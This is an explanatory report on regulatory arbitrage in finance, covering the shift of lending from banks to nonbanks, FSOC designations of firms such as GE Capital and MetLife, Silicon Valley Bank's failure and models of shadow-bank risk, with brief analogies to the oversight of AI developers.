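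Nonbanks held about 20% of these loans in 1993 and 70% in 2014. At first the main buyers were collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), companies that buy a pool of loans with money from selling bonds. Hedge funds, private equity firms and mutual funds became important later. The nonbank share grew fastest between 2002 and 2006, so the rules that followed the crisis cannot have started this movement and at most continued it.

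Older capital rules may have contributed, though, and the register can be used to check. When two banks own parts of the same loan in the same year, bad news about the borrower affects both equally. If the bank with less capital sells more often, the loan itself can't be the reason. Irani and colleagues found that banks with less capital did sell more often between 2002 and 2014. Loans that examiners had marked as troubled tie up more capital than sound ones, and the pattern was more than four times as strong for them. It was also stronger in years when banks found it hard to raise money.

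The average effect was small. A bank whose capital ratio was one point lower was about 0.16 percentage points more likely to sell some of its holding in a given year. Banks cut their holdings in 37% of cases, so most sales had other causes.

Nonbanks bought some of what the banks sold. When the banks in a syndicate had capital ratios 2.1 percentage points lower (one standard deviation), nonbanks held 3.25 percentage points more of the loan. Their average share was about 23%. This result is weaker evidence than the previous one because it compares different loans, which differ in many ways.

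Banks short of capital may also be badly run, and so might sell loans for reasons unrelated to the rules. To address this problem, Irani and colleagues used a surprise in the American version of Basel III. International regulators had published the agreement in 2010, and banks had time to prepare for it. But in June 2012 the US agencies proposed rules that were harsher in some respects. Banks would be able to count mortgage servicing rights towards their capital only up to 10% of their common equity, down from 50%. Because of their mortgage business, some banks were suddenly much further from the new standard than they had expected. Their company loans were about as likely to default as those of other banks.

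Those banks sold more of their company loans over the next three months. Each extra point of capital shortfall raised the chance of a sale by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 2.5% that quarter. Nonbanks' share also rose more in the loans these banks had funded. The published estimates imply a rise of about 0.1 percentage points for each point of shortfall. That is very small, but it covers only one quarter and a rule that was still a proposal.

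This is probably the cleanest evidence that capital rules push loans out of banks, but the effect is modest, and much too small to explain a rise from 20% to 70%. Irani and colleagues call their findings "a partial explanation" and mention new technology and investors' knowledge of particular markets as other possible reasons for the growth.

Most buyers of the loans that moved were independent of the banks that sold them, unlike the bank conduits of the 2000s. There was only very weak evidence that banks short of capital passed loans to their own nonbank subsidiaries.

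Lending shifted in other markets too. Irani and colleagues cite research on Germany, where stricter capital requirements after 2010 moved some consumer lending to websites that match savers with borrowers. They also cite a study of an American law that limited how credit card companies could manage risk, after which some people borrowed from finance companies instead. But another study they mention attributes part of the nonbank growth in syndicated loans to deregulation, which had let banks enter more kinds of business. So an increase in nonbank lending does not reliably indicate that rules have tightened.

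### The leveraged lending guidance

In March 2013 the three main US bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout. The regulators warned that total debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) would raise concerns in most industries. Supervisors told banks which loans they disliked, and examiners followed up, but the guidance did not change how much capital a bank needed.

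Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied the guidance's effects in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*. The guidance mainly affected large banks under close supervision, and even they responded only after regulators issued clarifications. The most important was a set of answers to common questions in November 2014. Regulated banks' share of new term loans to risky companies fell noticeably only after that date.

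The delay is stronger evidence that supervision caused the change, because banks leaving the market for commercial reasons would have had no particular reason to wait for a document from their supervisors. The guidance was addressed to small banks too, but the banks that changed course were those that examiners watched closely. This suggests that close supervision can move activity even when the written rule is the same for everyone, which makes it the closest case in finance to the worry that watching a few AI developers intensively could push risky activity to others.

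Nonbanks took over the lending that these banks gave up. Kim and colleagues did not find that the nonbanks had laxer lending standards than the banks. They found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. If so, the banks were still funding loans to indebted companies, but indirectly, through the nonbanks.

Two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025. The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC called it "overly restrictive" in a joint statement and blamed it for pushing leveraged lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC, 2025). They thus used a version of Goodhart's argument to justify loosening a rule. Each bank may now choose its own definition of a leveraged loan, and examiners will judge the lending by general principles of sound banking.

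The statement is useful evidence of what regulators believe, but it does not estimate how much lending moved because of the guidance. The agencies also gave a procedural reason for the withdrawal. Congress's audit office had found that the guidance counted as a formal rule, which the agencies should have sent to Congress but never did. Members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the agencies in a November 2025 letter to withdraw the guidance and complained that examiners were still enforcing it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). The Federal Reserve, the third agency behind the guidance, had not withdrawn its own version that month.

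The withdrawal also makes it possible to test whether the guidance was what kept banks out. If it was, they should win back some of the business, though perhaps not all of it, since their competitors have had more than a decade to build up staff, investors and relationships with borrowers. Money market funds likewise kept growing after most of the caps on deposit interest had gone.

### What nonbanks could not take over

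The loans that moved were mostly ones the lender could sell. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same four economists who estimated the 60%, compares two kinds of mortgage. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy "conforming" mortgages, which are below a certain size, but not "jumbo" mortgages, which are above it. After the crisis, few private investors wanted jumbo loans either. A lender that makes a jumbo loan therefore usually has to keep it, perhaps for decades. A bank can fund it with deposits, but a nonbank mortgage company has no comparable source of money.

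Between 2008 and 2017, nonbanks gained about 30 percentage points of market share in conforming mortgages. They made no substantial gain in jumbo mortgages, where banks kept around 80% or more of the market.

The banks' share of mortgages jumps by 30 points exactly at the size limit, where the lender's ability to sell the loan changes abruptly. Wealthier people take out larger mortgages and may prefer banks, but that preference should raise the banks' share gradually as loans get bigger, because borrowers just above the limit are hardly richer than those just below it.

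Differences in regulation don't explain the jump well either. Buchak and colleagues compared banks only with other banks, which all face the same regulation, and found that the market share of those with plenty of capital also jumped at the limit, by about 10%. So the jump seems to depend on lenders' ability to hold loans.

Company lending has a similar divide, between credit lines and term loans. A credit line is a promise to lend whenever the borrower asks, so its provider must be able to find cash at short notice. Irani and colleagues found that when a US bank sold its part of a credit line, the buyer was another bank about 92% of the time. For term loans, the buyer was a nonbank about two-thirds of the time. Banks with little capital were no more likely than others to sell their credit lines.

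These findings support Goodhart's observation that little activity moves when the substitutes outside the regulatory boundary are poor. They also suggest that regulators can predict whether an activity will move by asking what it needs and whether firms outside the boundary can get it.

Banks also adapt to stricter rules. Buchak and colleagues simulated an increase in capital requirements to 9%. In the simulation, the mortgage lending that banks kept on their own books fell by 88%, but their total mortgage lending fell by only 25% because they sold most of the new loans. Nonbanks filled part of the gap, and lending by banks and nonbanks together fell by 10%. Most of the adjustment therefore took place inside the regulated banks, which began to behave more like nonbanks. A model's predictions about so large a change deserve some caution, but real banks behaved similarly. When their capital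 ran low, they made more of the loans that were easy to sell and fewer of the others.

The same model suggests that enforcement actions, lawsuits and other constraints unrelated to capital did more to move mortgages to nonbanks after 2012 than higher capital requirements did. This fits what happened with the leveraged lending guidance, when pressure from supervisors moved lending without any change in capital rules. "Stricter regulation" in the 60% estimate therefore includes a good deal of legal risk that banks created through their own conduct before 2008.

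Tighter rules should reduce lending more where lenders can't easily sell their mortgages. Britain has no large market for such sales, so Buchak and colleagues expect higher capital requirements to reduce lending there by substantially more than in the United States. American nonbanks depend heavily on selling their loans. If selling through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became one percentage point more expensive, the model predicts that nonbanks would lend $600 billion less and banks $106 billion more. The government can therefore shrink the nonbank mortgage sector considerably by changing the terms on which it buys or guarantees loans, without supervising any nonbank.

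### A move to safer assets

Money that moves in response to stricter rules doesn't always go somewhere riskier. In 2014 the SEC tightened the rules for money market funds in response to the run that followed Lehman's collapse, and the main changes took effect in October 2016. Prime funds for institutions had to let their share price move with the value of their assets instead of rounding it to $1. All prime funds could now charge a fee for withdrawals or suspend them if they ran short of assets they could sell quickly. Funds that invested almost entirely in government debt were exempt from both changes.

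Investors moved more than $1 trillion from prime funds to government funds, most of it in the year before the deadline. A shift of that size just as the rules changed is hard to explain any other way, especially since many of the same companies managed both kinds of fund.

This was clearly Goodhart's mechanism, since investors who wanted a steady $1 share moved to the closest substitute. But the substitute held safer assets, and the SEC regulated it too. The result depended on which funds the SEC exempted. If it had exempted funds that held riskier debt, investors who wanted a steady $1 share could have moved their money there.

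The reform forced banks and companies that had borrowed from prime funds to find the money elsewhere. It also did not make the remaining prime funds safe from runs, and the Fed had to rescue them for a second time in March 2020.

### How big the sector is now

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial regulators of the largest economies, publishes the standard figures on nonbank finance. It put the assets of nonbank financial institutions at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. This total doesn't measure how much business moved out of banks, though people often quote it as if it did.

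Most of the nonbank sector has little to do with activity moving to avoid bank rules. The total includes pension funds and insurers, whose main business was never done by banks, and investment funds that own ordinary shares. It also rises with the stock market. If a pension fund owns $100 of shares and their price rises by a fifth, the nonbank sector grows by $20, even though no loan has moved and no rule has changed. The sector also grows when an ageing population saves more for retirement.

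The FSB's narrower measure covers only the activities that regulators think could pose bank-like risks, such as a run. It came to $76.3 trillion, about 30% of the broad total, and consists mostly of investment funds whose investors can withdraw their money at short notice. It is a better guide than the broad total to how much run-prone finance exists outside banks, but it doesn't show how much moved there because of stricter bank rules. It includes a bond fund whether or not those rules led its investors to leave a bank.

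## What happened when regulators named systemically important firms?

After the 2008 crisis, Congress let officials designate individual nonbanks for oversight by a bank supervisor. They designated four firms, three of them insurers, in 2013 and 2014. By October 2018 all four designations had ended, and officials have not designated any firm since.

### The Council and section 113

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the heads of the federal financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury Secretary. An independent insurance expert also votes, and state regulators take part without a vote. Section 113 of the Act lets the Council place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by designating it. Lawyers and journalists usually call a designated firm a "systemically important financial institution", or SIFI.

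The Council can act on either of two grounds, which it restated in the Federal Register (2026). It can find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, or that the company's size, connections or mix of activities could do so. The word "could" suggests that the Council need not show that distress is likely. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary.

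The Council reviews a company in two stages. It first evaluates the company using public information and what other regulators already know, then votes on whether to begin a more detailed study. The company can argue its case at a hearing before the final decision and can challenge that decision in court. The Council must review every designation at least once a year, and it needs the same two-thirds majority to remove one.

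The Fed supervises a designated company alongside its existing regulators. The Fed sets standards for the company's capital, liquid assets and risk management, and the company must plan for its own orderly failure. Unlike a bank, the company gets no public backstop in return, so it has good reason to avoid designation.

### The four firms

*And Then There Was One* (2017), a note by the law firm Dechert, gives the dates of the designations. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Last SIFI Falls* (2018) describes how each designation ended.

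| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, insurer | 8 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | Divided Council vote |
| GE Capital, lender | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | Unanimous Council vote, after it sold most of its lending business |
| Prudential, insurer | 19 September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife, insurer | 18 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | Court ruling; the government's appeal ended in January 2018 |

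AIG was an obvious candidate for designation because the government had rescued it in 2008, but it had already shrunk by the time the Council named it. The heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency voted against removing the designation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI Designation Falls* (2017). By then President Trump had ordered a review of the designation process. Prudential shed its own designation a year later without a restructuring like GE Capital's.

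We can learn little from the insurers' experience about how well the strictest rules work, because those rules never fully applied to them. The Fed proposed capital requirements for designated insurers in 2016 but had not completed them when the last insurer left the list.

### How GE Capital got off the list

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best evidence that designation can make a firm safer. When the Council designated GE Capital, the firm was lending to 57 million American consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers, and it was the country's largest issuer of commercial paper. The Council worried mainly about the firm's dependence on commercial paper and other short-term funding, and about its leading position in several funding markets.

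In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. About a year later, GE reported that GE Capital had cut its outstanding commercial paper from $43 billion to $5 billion and its consumer loans from $72 billion to $4 billion. Total assets had fallen from $549 billion to $265 billion, as the trade magazine Monitor Daily also reported. GE Capital's cash went from about 1.3 times its commercial paper to about 15 times, so a run on the paper would no longer have forced it to sell loans at whatever price it could get.

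The Council then rescinded the company's designation. In U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016), Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called this proof that designation was "a two-way process". The company had started discussing its plans with the regulators' staff in early 2015, so it had a fair idea of what would satisfy them.

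It is less clear how much of the shrinkage was due to designation. The failure plan GE Capital submitted to regulators describes several years of cuts to its balance sheet and short-term funding. GE announced the sale three months before the Fed published its detailed standards for the company in July 2015, and the first of them took effect in January 2016. GE may well have been trying to escape those standards, which would count as a success for designation, but it also wanted to concentrate on making engines and turbines.

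The loans GE Capital sold went to new owners. Wells Fargo, a closely supervised bank, bought a large part of its business lending. Canada's national pension fund manager bought Antares, which lends to companies owned by private equity firms. Designation may therefore have moved some lending to owners subject to lighter rules, though a pension fund is much less exposed to a run than a company funded by commercial paper.

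Few other firms could easily restructure as GE Capital did. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called the restructuring "radical surgery" and asked whether other designated firms would have to go as far. GE could give up lending because it still had an industrial business, whereas an insurer that gave up insurance would have no business left.

### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife sued to overturn its designation instead of shrinking. On 30 March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, struck down the designation as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly justified. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she faulted the Council for not analysing how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. The Council had instead assumed MetLife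 was in distress and asked what damage would follow.

Collyer held that this broke the Council's own 2012 guidance. An agency may change how it interprets a law if it explains why, but the Council insisted it had changed nothing. According to *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"*, she found two unexplained departures from the guidance and wrote that the Council had "hardly adhered to any standard" in assessing the threat. The Council could have fixed this problem by rewriting the guidance.

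Collyer's other objection was harder to fix. The Council had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the cost has no bearing on whether the company's distress would endanger anyone else. Collyer drew on a Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that a regulator that doesn't consider costs cannot know whether its decision does more harm than good, and so cannot show that the decision is reasonable.

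This makes designation depend on a firm's chance of failure, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose an insurer's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If Fed supervision would halve the chance of failure, supervision is worth $250 million a year, and if it costs $400 million a year, the Council should not designate the insurer. But if the chance of failure is really 1 in 500, supervision is worth $500 million a year and the Council should designate. Big insurers fail too rarely for anyone to tell whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000.

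The Council's defenders can reply that the law was written for this kind of rare disaster. Critics can object that without some estimate of likelihood, the Council could designate almost any large company by imagining its collapse. The statute's wording supports the defenders on likelihood, because its test is only what distress "could" do.

The government appealed, then paused the case in 2017 while the Treasury reviewed designations, and dropped the appeal after the change of administration. No higher court settled the matter, so one trial judge's opinion is still the main ruling on what section 113 requires.

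### Three changes of direction

The Council has since revised its guidance twice and proposed a third revision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the revisions have followed changes of president.

The dispute is about what the Council should do first when it sees a risk. Under an activities-based approach, it looks for dangerous products or practices across the financial system and asks the agencies that already regulate them to act. It considers designating a company only if that fails. In December 2019, during the first Trump administration, the Council adopted this sequence and expected to designate companies "only in rare instances". In November 2023, under President Biden, it dropped the sequence so it could choose whichever tool suited the risk. In March 2026, it voted unanimously to propose restoring it.

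| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the Council try activities first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it weigh costs and benefits before designating? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat? | Severe damage to the wider economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

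The 2026 proposal also includes a new provision for the Council to consider whether regulation itself holds back economic growth, and to treat that as a possible risk to financial stability. Under another new provision, the Council would first review a company and then identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, generally expecting them to address the danger within 180 days. A company could therefore avoid designation by acting early, whereas GE Capital acted after it was designated.

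The Council concedes in the proposal that nobody can predict company failures well. It would use the likelihood assessment to study what might cause distress, rather than to show that distress was "reasonably likely". That softens the requirement, though a company's lawyers could still challenge the new estimates.

The proposal does not appear to have become final. Comments closed on 14 May. On 15 July the Council heard a summary of them and said it would keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the Council's next meeting, mentions no decision on the proposal. The 2023 guidance remains in force until the Council adopts a replacement.

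The easier rules of 2023 have not produced any designations either. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The Council's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met in that period, because the Council had selected no company for it to consider. Other committees kept watching for risks, and the inspectors suggested changing the designations committee's charter so that it has to meet only when a company is under detailed review. Written hurdles therefore can't fully explain the lack of designations, and officials also have to be willing to pick a company and defend the choice.

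### Name the firm or regulate the activity?

The Treasury's main argument for starting with activities is that it avoids the need to "single out individual firms", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. Financial Advisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, Dodd-Frank's Watchdog Is in Retreat* points out that the Council named Prudential and MetLife but not Berkshire Hathaway or BlackRock, the world's largest money manager. If designation makes one insurer's policies more expensive, customers can buy from an insurer the Council didn't name, which is Goodhart's boundary problem at the level of a single company.

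Designation can also miss a risk that many smaller firms share. Fifty funds might each invest $20 billion in the same kind of bond. None would look important enough to designate, but if all their investors wanted their money back, the funds would together have to sell up to $1 trillion of bonds. The Reserve Primary Fund, whose losses set off the run on money market funds in 2008, held less than 2% of that industry's assets. A rule for all money market funds would have covered it, even though it was probably too small for a list of the few largest firms in finance.

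The fund industry's trade body, ICI, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). It has an interest in the outcome because its members include firms that the Council might otherwise designate. Consumer groups opposed the proposal. Americans for Financial Reform warns in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that the Council would weaken its own power over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms.

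Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), all law professors, argue in *Regulating Entities and Activities* that regulators should oversee both firms and activities, because each approach addresses dangers the other misses. They wrote as the Council was preparing its first shift towards an activities-based approach.

One argument for naming firms is that a company's riskiness depends on how its activities combine and how well it manages them together. A company that lends for long periods, borrows for short ones and sells guarantees might comply with a separate rule for each activity and still collapse, because the same shock can hit all three. Its creditors would then take losses, and its hurried sales would push down the price of assets that other firms hold. A supervisor responsible for the whole company can see the combination and demand more capital against it. Another argument is that regulators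 find it easier to identify a dangerous company than a dangerous activity, since almost any activity is harmless on a small enough scale.

In their view, rules for activities work better when many firms make the same bet, as in the example of the 50 funds. Such rules also give firms less reason to move business elsewhere, because they apply to any firm that takes up the activity.

Their strongest objection to starting with activities is that the Council has no power to regulate them. It can only make recommendations, which the responsible agency can ignore, and American financial regulation is split among so many agencies that some activities have no obvious regulator. By 2019 the Council had used its formal power to recommend regulation of an activity only once, when it urged the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2012 to reform money market funds. The SEC adopted its own milder version,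 the 2014 reform that sent investors into government funds but left the remaining prime funds vulnerable to runs.

The only trial of this approach achieved a good deal but still fell short. The Council's 2026 proposal would add a procedure for asking an agency in writing how it intends to address a risk, with a deadline for the reply, but the agency could still decline to act. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that the Council accepts its approach may be less precise where several regulators have to co-ordinate, so it would keep designation in reserve.

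Holding designation in reserve is useful only if companies believe the Council might use it. A regulator with no binding power over an activity has more influence if it can threaten to designate the firms involved. That threat is weak because the Council has made no new designation in more than a decade and firms would have 180 days to avoid one. Kress and colleagues make the better argument here, but they concede that the activities half of their plan would need a single regulator for financial stability, which Congress has shown little sign of creating.

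### Silicon Valley Bank

The Council doesn't need to name banks, because Congress and the Fed sort them by size. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets and let the Fed decide how strict to be with banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it was the sixteenth-largest bank in the country, with about $209 billion in assets, but the Fed had put it in the lightest of its four categories for large banks.

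The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. Insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits by value.

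The law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to resolve a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The systemic risk exception lets officials set that rule aside when following it would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Using the exception requires approval from two-thirds of the corporation's board, two-thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. On 12 March 2023, officials used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which was about half as big.

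Officials had thus treated both banks as too small for the strictest rules, then decided over a weekend that it was unsafe to let their uninsured depositors take losses. The danger came more from the banks' similarity to others than from their size. Many regional banks also had large uninsured deposits and bonds that had lost value, so losses for depositors at one bank would have given depositors at the rest a reason to run. A fixed threshold, whether in dollars or in an AI law's units of computing power, does not measure that similarity.

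But a stricter tier might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was already regulated, and its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses. The Fed's review, published that April, counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review primarily blamed the bank's managers, but also found that supervisors had been too slow to make them fix the problems, and that lighter rules and more lenient supervision had contributed. The Fed's 2022 stress test for large banks had assumed falling interest rates, so the bank could have taken and passed it without anyone learning what rising rates would do to its bonds.

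## Did the move outside make finance more dangerous?

The move probably didn't make finance more dangerous overall, though some of what moved is dangerous and regulators can't measure all of it. Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervision, and many lightly supervised lenders have never needed rescuing, so how closely a firm is supervised is by itself a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The overall effect depends on how much activity moved, how much riskier it became, and how much safer the rules made the banks.

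### How much migration a rule can survive

Suppose banks do all the lending in a market, and each unit of it carries risk h, meaning the average yearly cost to everyone, including the cost of public rescues. A new rule lowers the risk of lending that stays in banks to c. A share m of the lending moves outside, where each unit carries risk u, which is greater than c. Total risk is now

(1 − m) × c + m × u.

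The rule has made the system safer if that total is less than h, which is true when

m < (h − c) / (u − c).

The top of the fraction is the risk the rule removes from each unit that stays. The bottom is how much more risk a unit that leaves carries than one that stays.

If h = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 1.5 (illustrative numbers, not estimates), the break-even share is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. If 20% of lending moves, total risk falls from 1 to 0.62, even though the lending that moved became 50% riskier. If 70% moves, total risk rises to 1.17.

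It takes less migration to cancel the benefit of a weak rule. If the rule lowers bank risk only to 0.9, the break-even share drops to 17%. If lending outside is safer than bank lending was before the rule, no amount of migration can cancel the benefit. The move from prime to government money market funds in 2016 was probably an example of this.

The mortgage research suggests that m, the share of business that migrated, was roughly a sixth. Banks made about 70% of American home loans before the crisis, and the best-known study attributes about 12 percentage points of their lost share to regulation. With h and c as above, that much migration would cancel the benefit only if mortgages outside the banks were almost four times as risky as bank mortgages were before the rules.

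The formula leaves out three things that are important in finance. It treats the two groups of firms as separate, but if banks lend to the nonbanks that took their business, losses outside also raise c. It also holds the total volume of lending fixed. If 20% of lending moves and the nonbanks then add new loans equal to 30% of the original market, total risk is 1.07, so the rule has failed even though little lending moved. Finally, h, c and u are averages. Steady small losses can have the same average as one collapse every fifty years, but only the collapse brings down other firms.

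### What changes when shadow banks respond

The rule can also change the outside risk u. *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) estimates by how much, using a model of the American economy. Commercial banks in the model have insured deposits and must meet a capital requirement. Shadow banks have no deposit insurance or capital requirement, can suffer runs, and sometimes receive a government bailout. Both kinds of bank compete for the same shareholders' money.

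A higher capital requirement for commercial banks affects shadow banks in two opposing ways. Commercial banks issue fewer deposits, so cash-like savings become scarcer and savers accept lower interest on shadow banks' debt. Shadow banks then borrow more and become riskier. But the requirement also reduces the advantage that deposit insurance gives commercial banks, so shadow banks can attract shareholders with lower returns and have less need to take risks.

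The first effect turns out to be a little stronger. The table compares each requirement with a starting point of 10%.

| Capital requirement | Commercial bank defaults | Shadow bank defaults | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | −65% | +3% | 0.046% |
| 16% | −89% | +7% | 0.054% |
| 20% | −98% | +14% | 0.044% |
| 30% | −100% | +34% | 0.005% |

At 16%, the best level in the model, commercial banks' default rate falls from 0.23% to about 0.02% a quarter, while shadow banks' rises from 0.30% to about 0.32%. Shadow banks' share of the debt grows only from 32% to a little over 33%. Some activity therefore moves to shadow banks and becomes riskier, in line with the warning, but the system as a whole is still much safer. Above 16%, few bank failures are left to prevent, and the loss of cash-like savings begins to outweigh the gains.

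When Begenau and Landvoigt removed the first effect, shadow banks also became safer, with about 9% fewer defaults at a requirement of 16%. Contrary to the usual warning, tighter rules on one group don't always make the other riskier, because subsidised banks may already have been pushing their competitors into risk.

The model has limits that bias it toward a reassuring answer. Both kinds of bank hold identical assets, so it can't show risky borrowers moving to careless lenders. It also counts lenders as shadow banks only if they are funded by short-term debt that is vulnerable to runs, which leaves out mortgage companies that sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

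Begenau and Landvoigt also simulated the years after 2008. Raising the capital requirement from 8% to 11% added about one percentage point to the shadow banks' share of debt. Their share still fell by about ten points, because investors had learned that runs happen and the government had become less willing to pay for rescues. In the model, expected rescues affected the size of shadow banking far more than capital rules did.

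A second model deals with how to design rules when firms can avoid them. Kinda Hachem of the New York Fed describes it in Liberty Street Economics' *How Shadow Banking Reshapes the Optimal Mix of Regulation* (2025). Each bank in the model holds too little cash because it ignores how its own hurried sales in a panic would lower prices for every other bank. The regulator can make banks hold a minimum of cash at all times, and can also make them impose a minimum loss, or "haircut", on creditors who withdraw during a panic.

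Banks can avoid the cash rule by moving business into an off-balance-sheet vehicle, but they then have to pay creditors higher interest straight away. They can also avoid the haircut rule by giving creditors a credit line to draw on in a panic, which costs the bank little until the panic comes.

If banks could not avoid either rule, and panics were severe but rare, the regulator would rely more on the haircut rule. If banks can avoid the rules, the regulator has to keep each one mild enough that avoiding it costs a bank more than obeying it. This is harder with the haircut rule, because a bank pays for avoiding it only in a panic and ignores the harm its extra sales do to others.

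A regulator who doesn't know what avoidance costs can't be sure of setting either rule at the right level. Some business will then move outside regulation, and credit lines that undermine the haircut rule will lead to larger bailouts unless the regulator can commit beforehand to a limit. How much business moves therefore depends partly on how much the regulator knows. Hachem's evidence from real banks is thinner than the theory but consistent with it. European banks that issued more bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis also provided more credit lines, which may have protected the bonds' buyers from those losses.

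### The second rescue of money market funds

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down economies, investors ran from prime money market funds for the second time in twelve years. Institutions withdrew about 30% of their money from publicly offered prime funds in two weeks. The Fed lent to banks so they could buy assets from the funds, much as it had in 2008, and the run eased.

The 2014 reform may have made this run worse. Investors could see a fund nearing the point at which it could charge for withdrawals or suspend them, and they had good reason to leave before then. The SEC removed funds' power to suspend withdrawals in this way in 2023.

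But the reform had shifted money into government funds, leaving less in the funds that suffered runs. Government funds have historically been the least prone to large withdrawals, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

The 2020 rescue of the prime funds is the clearest evidence that the public can still bear the risk taken outside banks. As in 2008, the funds had paid nothing in advance for the support, and two rescues in twelve years give investors reason to expect a third. In Begenau and Landvoigt's model, a higher chance of a bailout makes shadow banks borrow much more and fail much more often. The 2020 rescue may therefore add to future risk.

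### Banks' loans to nonbanks

Some of the risk that left the banks has come back to them as loans to their competitors. US banks had committed $2.5 trillion to nonbank financial firms by the first half of 2025, including undrawn credit lines, according to Federal Reserve figures quoted in *Bank Lending, NBFIs, and the Changing Architecture of Credit* (Callahan, 2025).

Bank lending to nonbanks has been growing quickly. Bloomberg's *US Bank Lending to Competitors Surged 26% This Year, Fitch Says* (2025) reports that Fitch, a credit rating agency, counted about $363 billion of these new loans in 2025 up to late November, compared with $291 billion for all other types of loans combined. PYMNTS's *FDIC Finds Steep Rise in Loans From Banks to Nonbanks* (2026) reports that the FDIC, in its review of risks in 2026, put the compound growth rate at 22.7%, more than triple that of the next fastest-growing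 category.

Fitch attributes the growth partly to capital requirements, so the rules may be changing how bank money reaches companies more than whether it reaches them. The same thing may have happened after the 2013 leveraged lending guidance. In private credit, investment funds and similar firms lend directly to companies, and banks generally finance these lenders instead of making the loans themselves (Federal Reserve, August 2026).

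In ordinary times, lending to a fund is safer for a bank than making the loans itself. Suppose a fund makes $100 of loans with $70 from its investors and $30 from a bank, and the loans lose $20. The investors bear the whole loss and the bank gets its $30 back. If the bank had made the loans itself, it would have lost the $20. But a bank that lends through funds no longer decides who borrows, and it promises cash that many funds might want on the same day.

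*Measuring Counterparty Exposures to Private Credit* (Berg and Lee, 2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, estimates that banks and other lenders had lent private credit funds between $410 billion and $540 billion by the end of 2024. It traces $123 billion of commitments from the large banks that take the Fed's stress tests. Those banks had more than $1.6 trillion of core capital, so losing the full $123 billion would have cost them less than 8% of it. The $123 billion is an undercount, because many funds borrow through separate companies whose names don't reveal the fund behind them. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times larger before private credit alone could threaten the biggest banks.

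### Private credit under strain

US private credit funds grew from $240 billion in 2012 to about $1.9 trillion in 2025, according to Fed figures cited in *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?* (Kilgour, 2026). The industry's first serious scare came in September 2025, when First Brands, a car parts maker, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit, filed for bankruptcy amid allegations of fraud.

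Berg and Lee place these two bankruptcies in the wider market for company debt, which includes loans that banks arrange and sell, so the label they are often given, "private credit failures", fits them poorly. Several of the largest banks had lent to First Brands, as had some investment funds. If there was fraud, those banks did not spot it in time, despite being closely supervised. The two bankruptcies are therefore better evidence about lending standards in general than about lending outside the perimeter.

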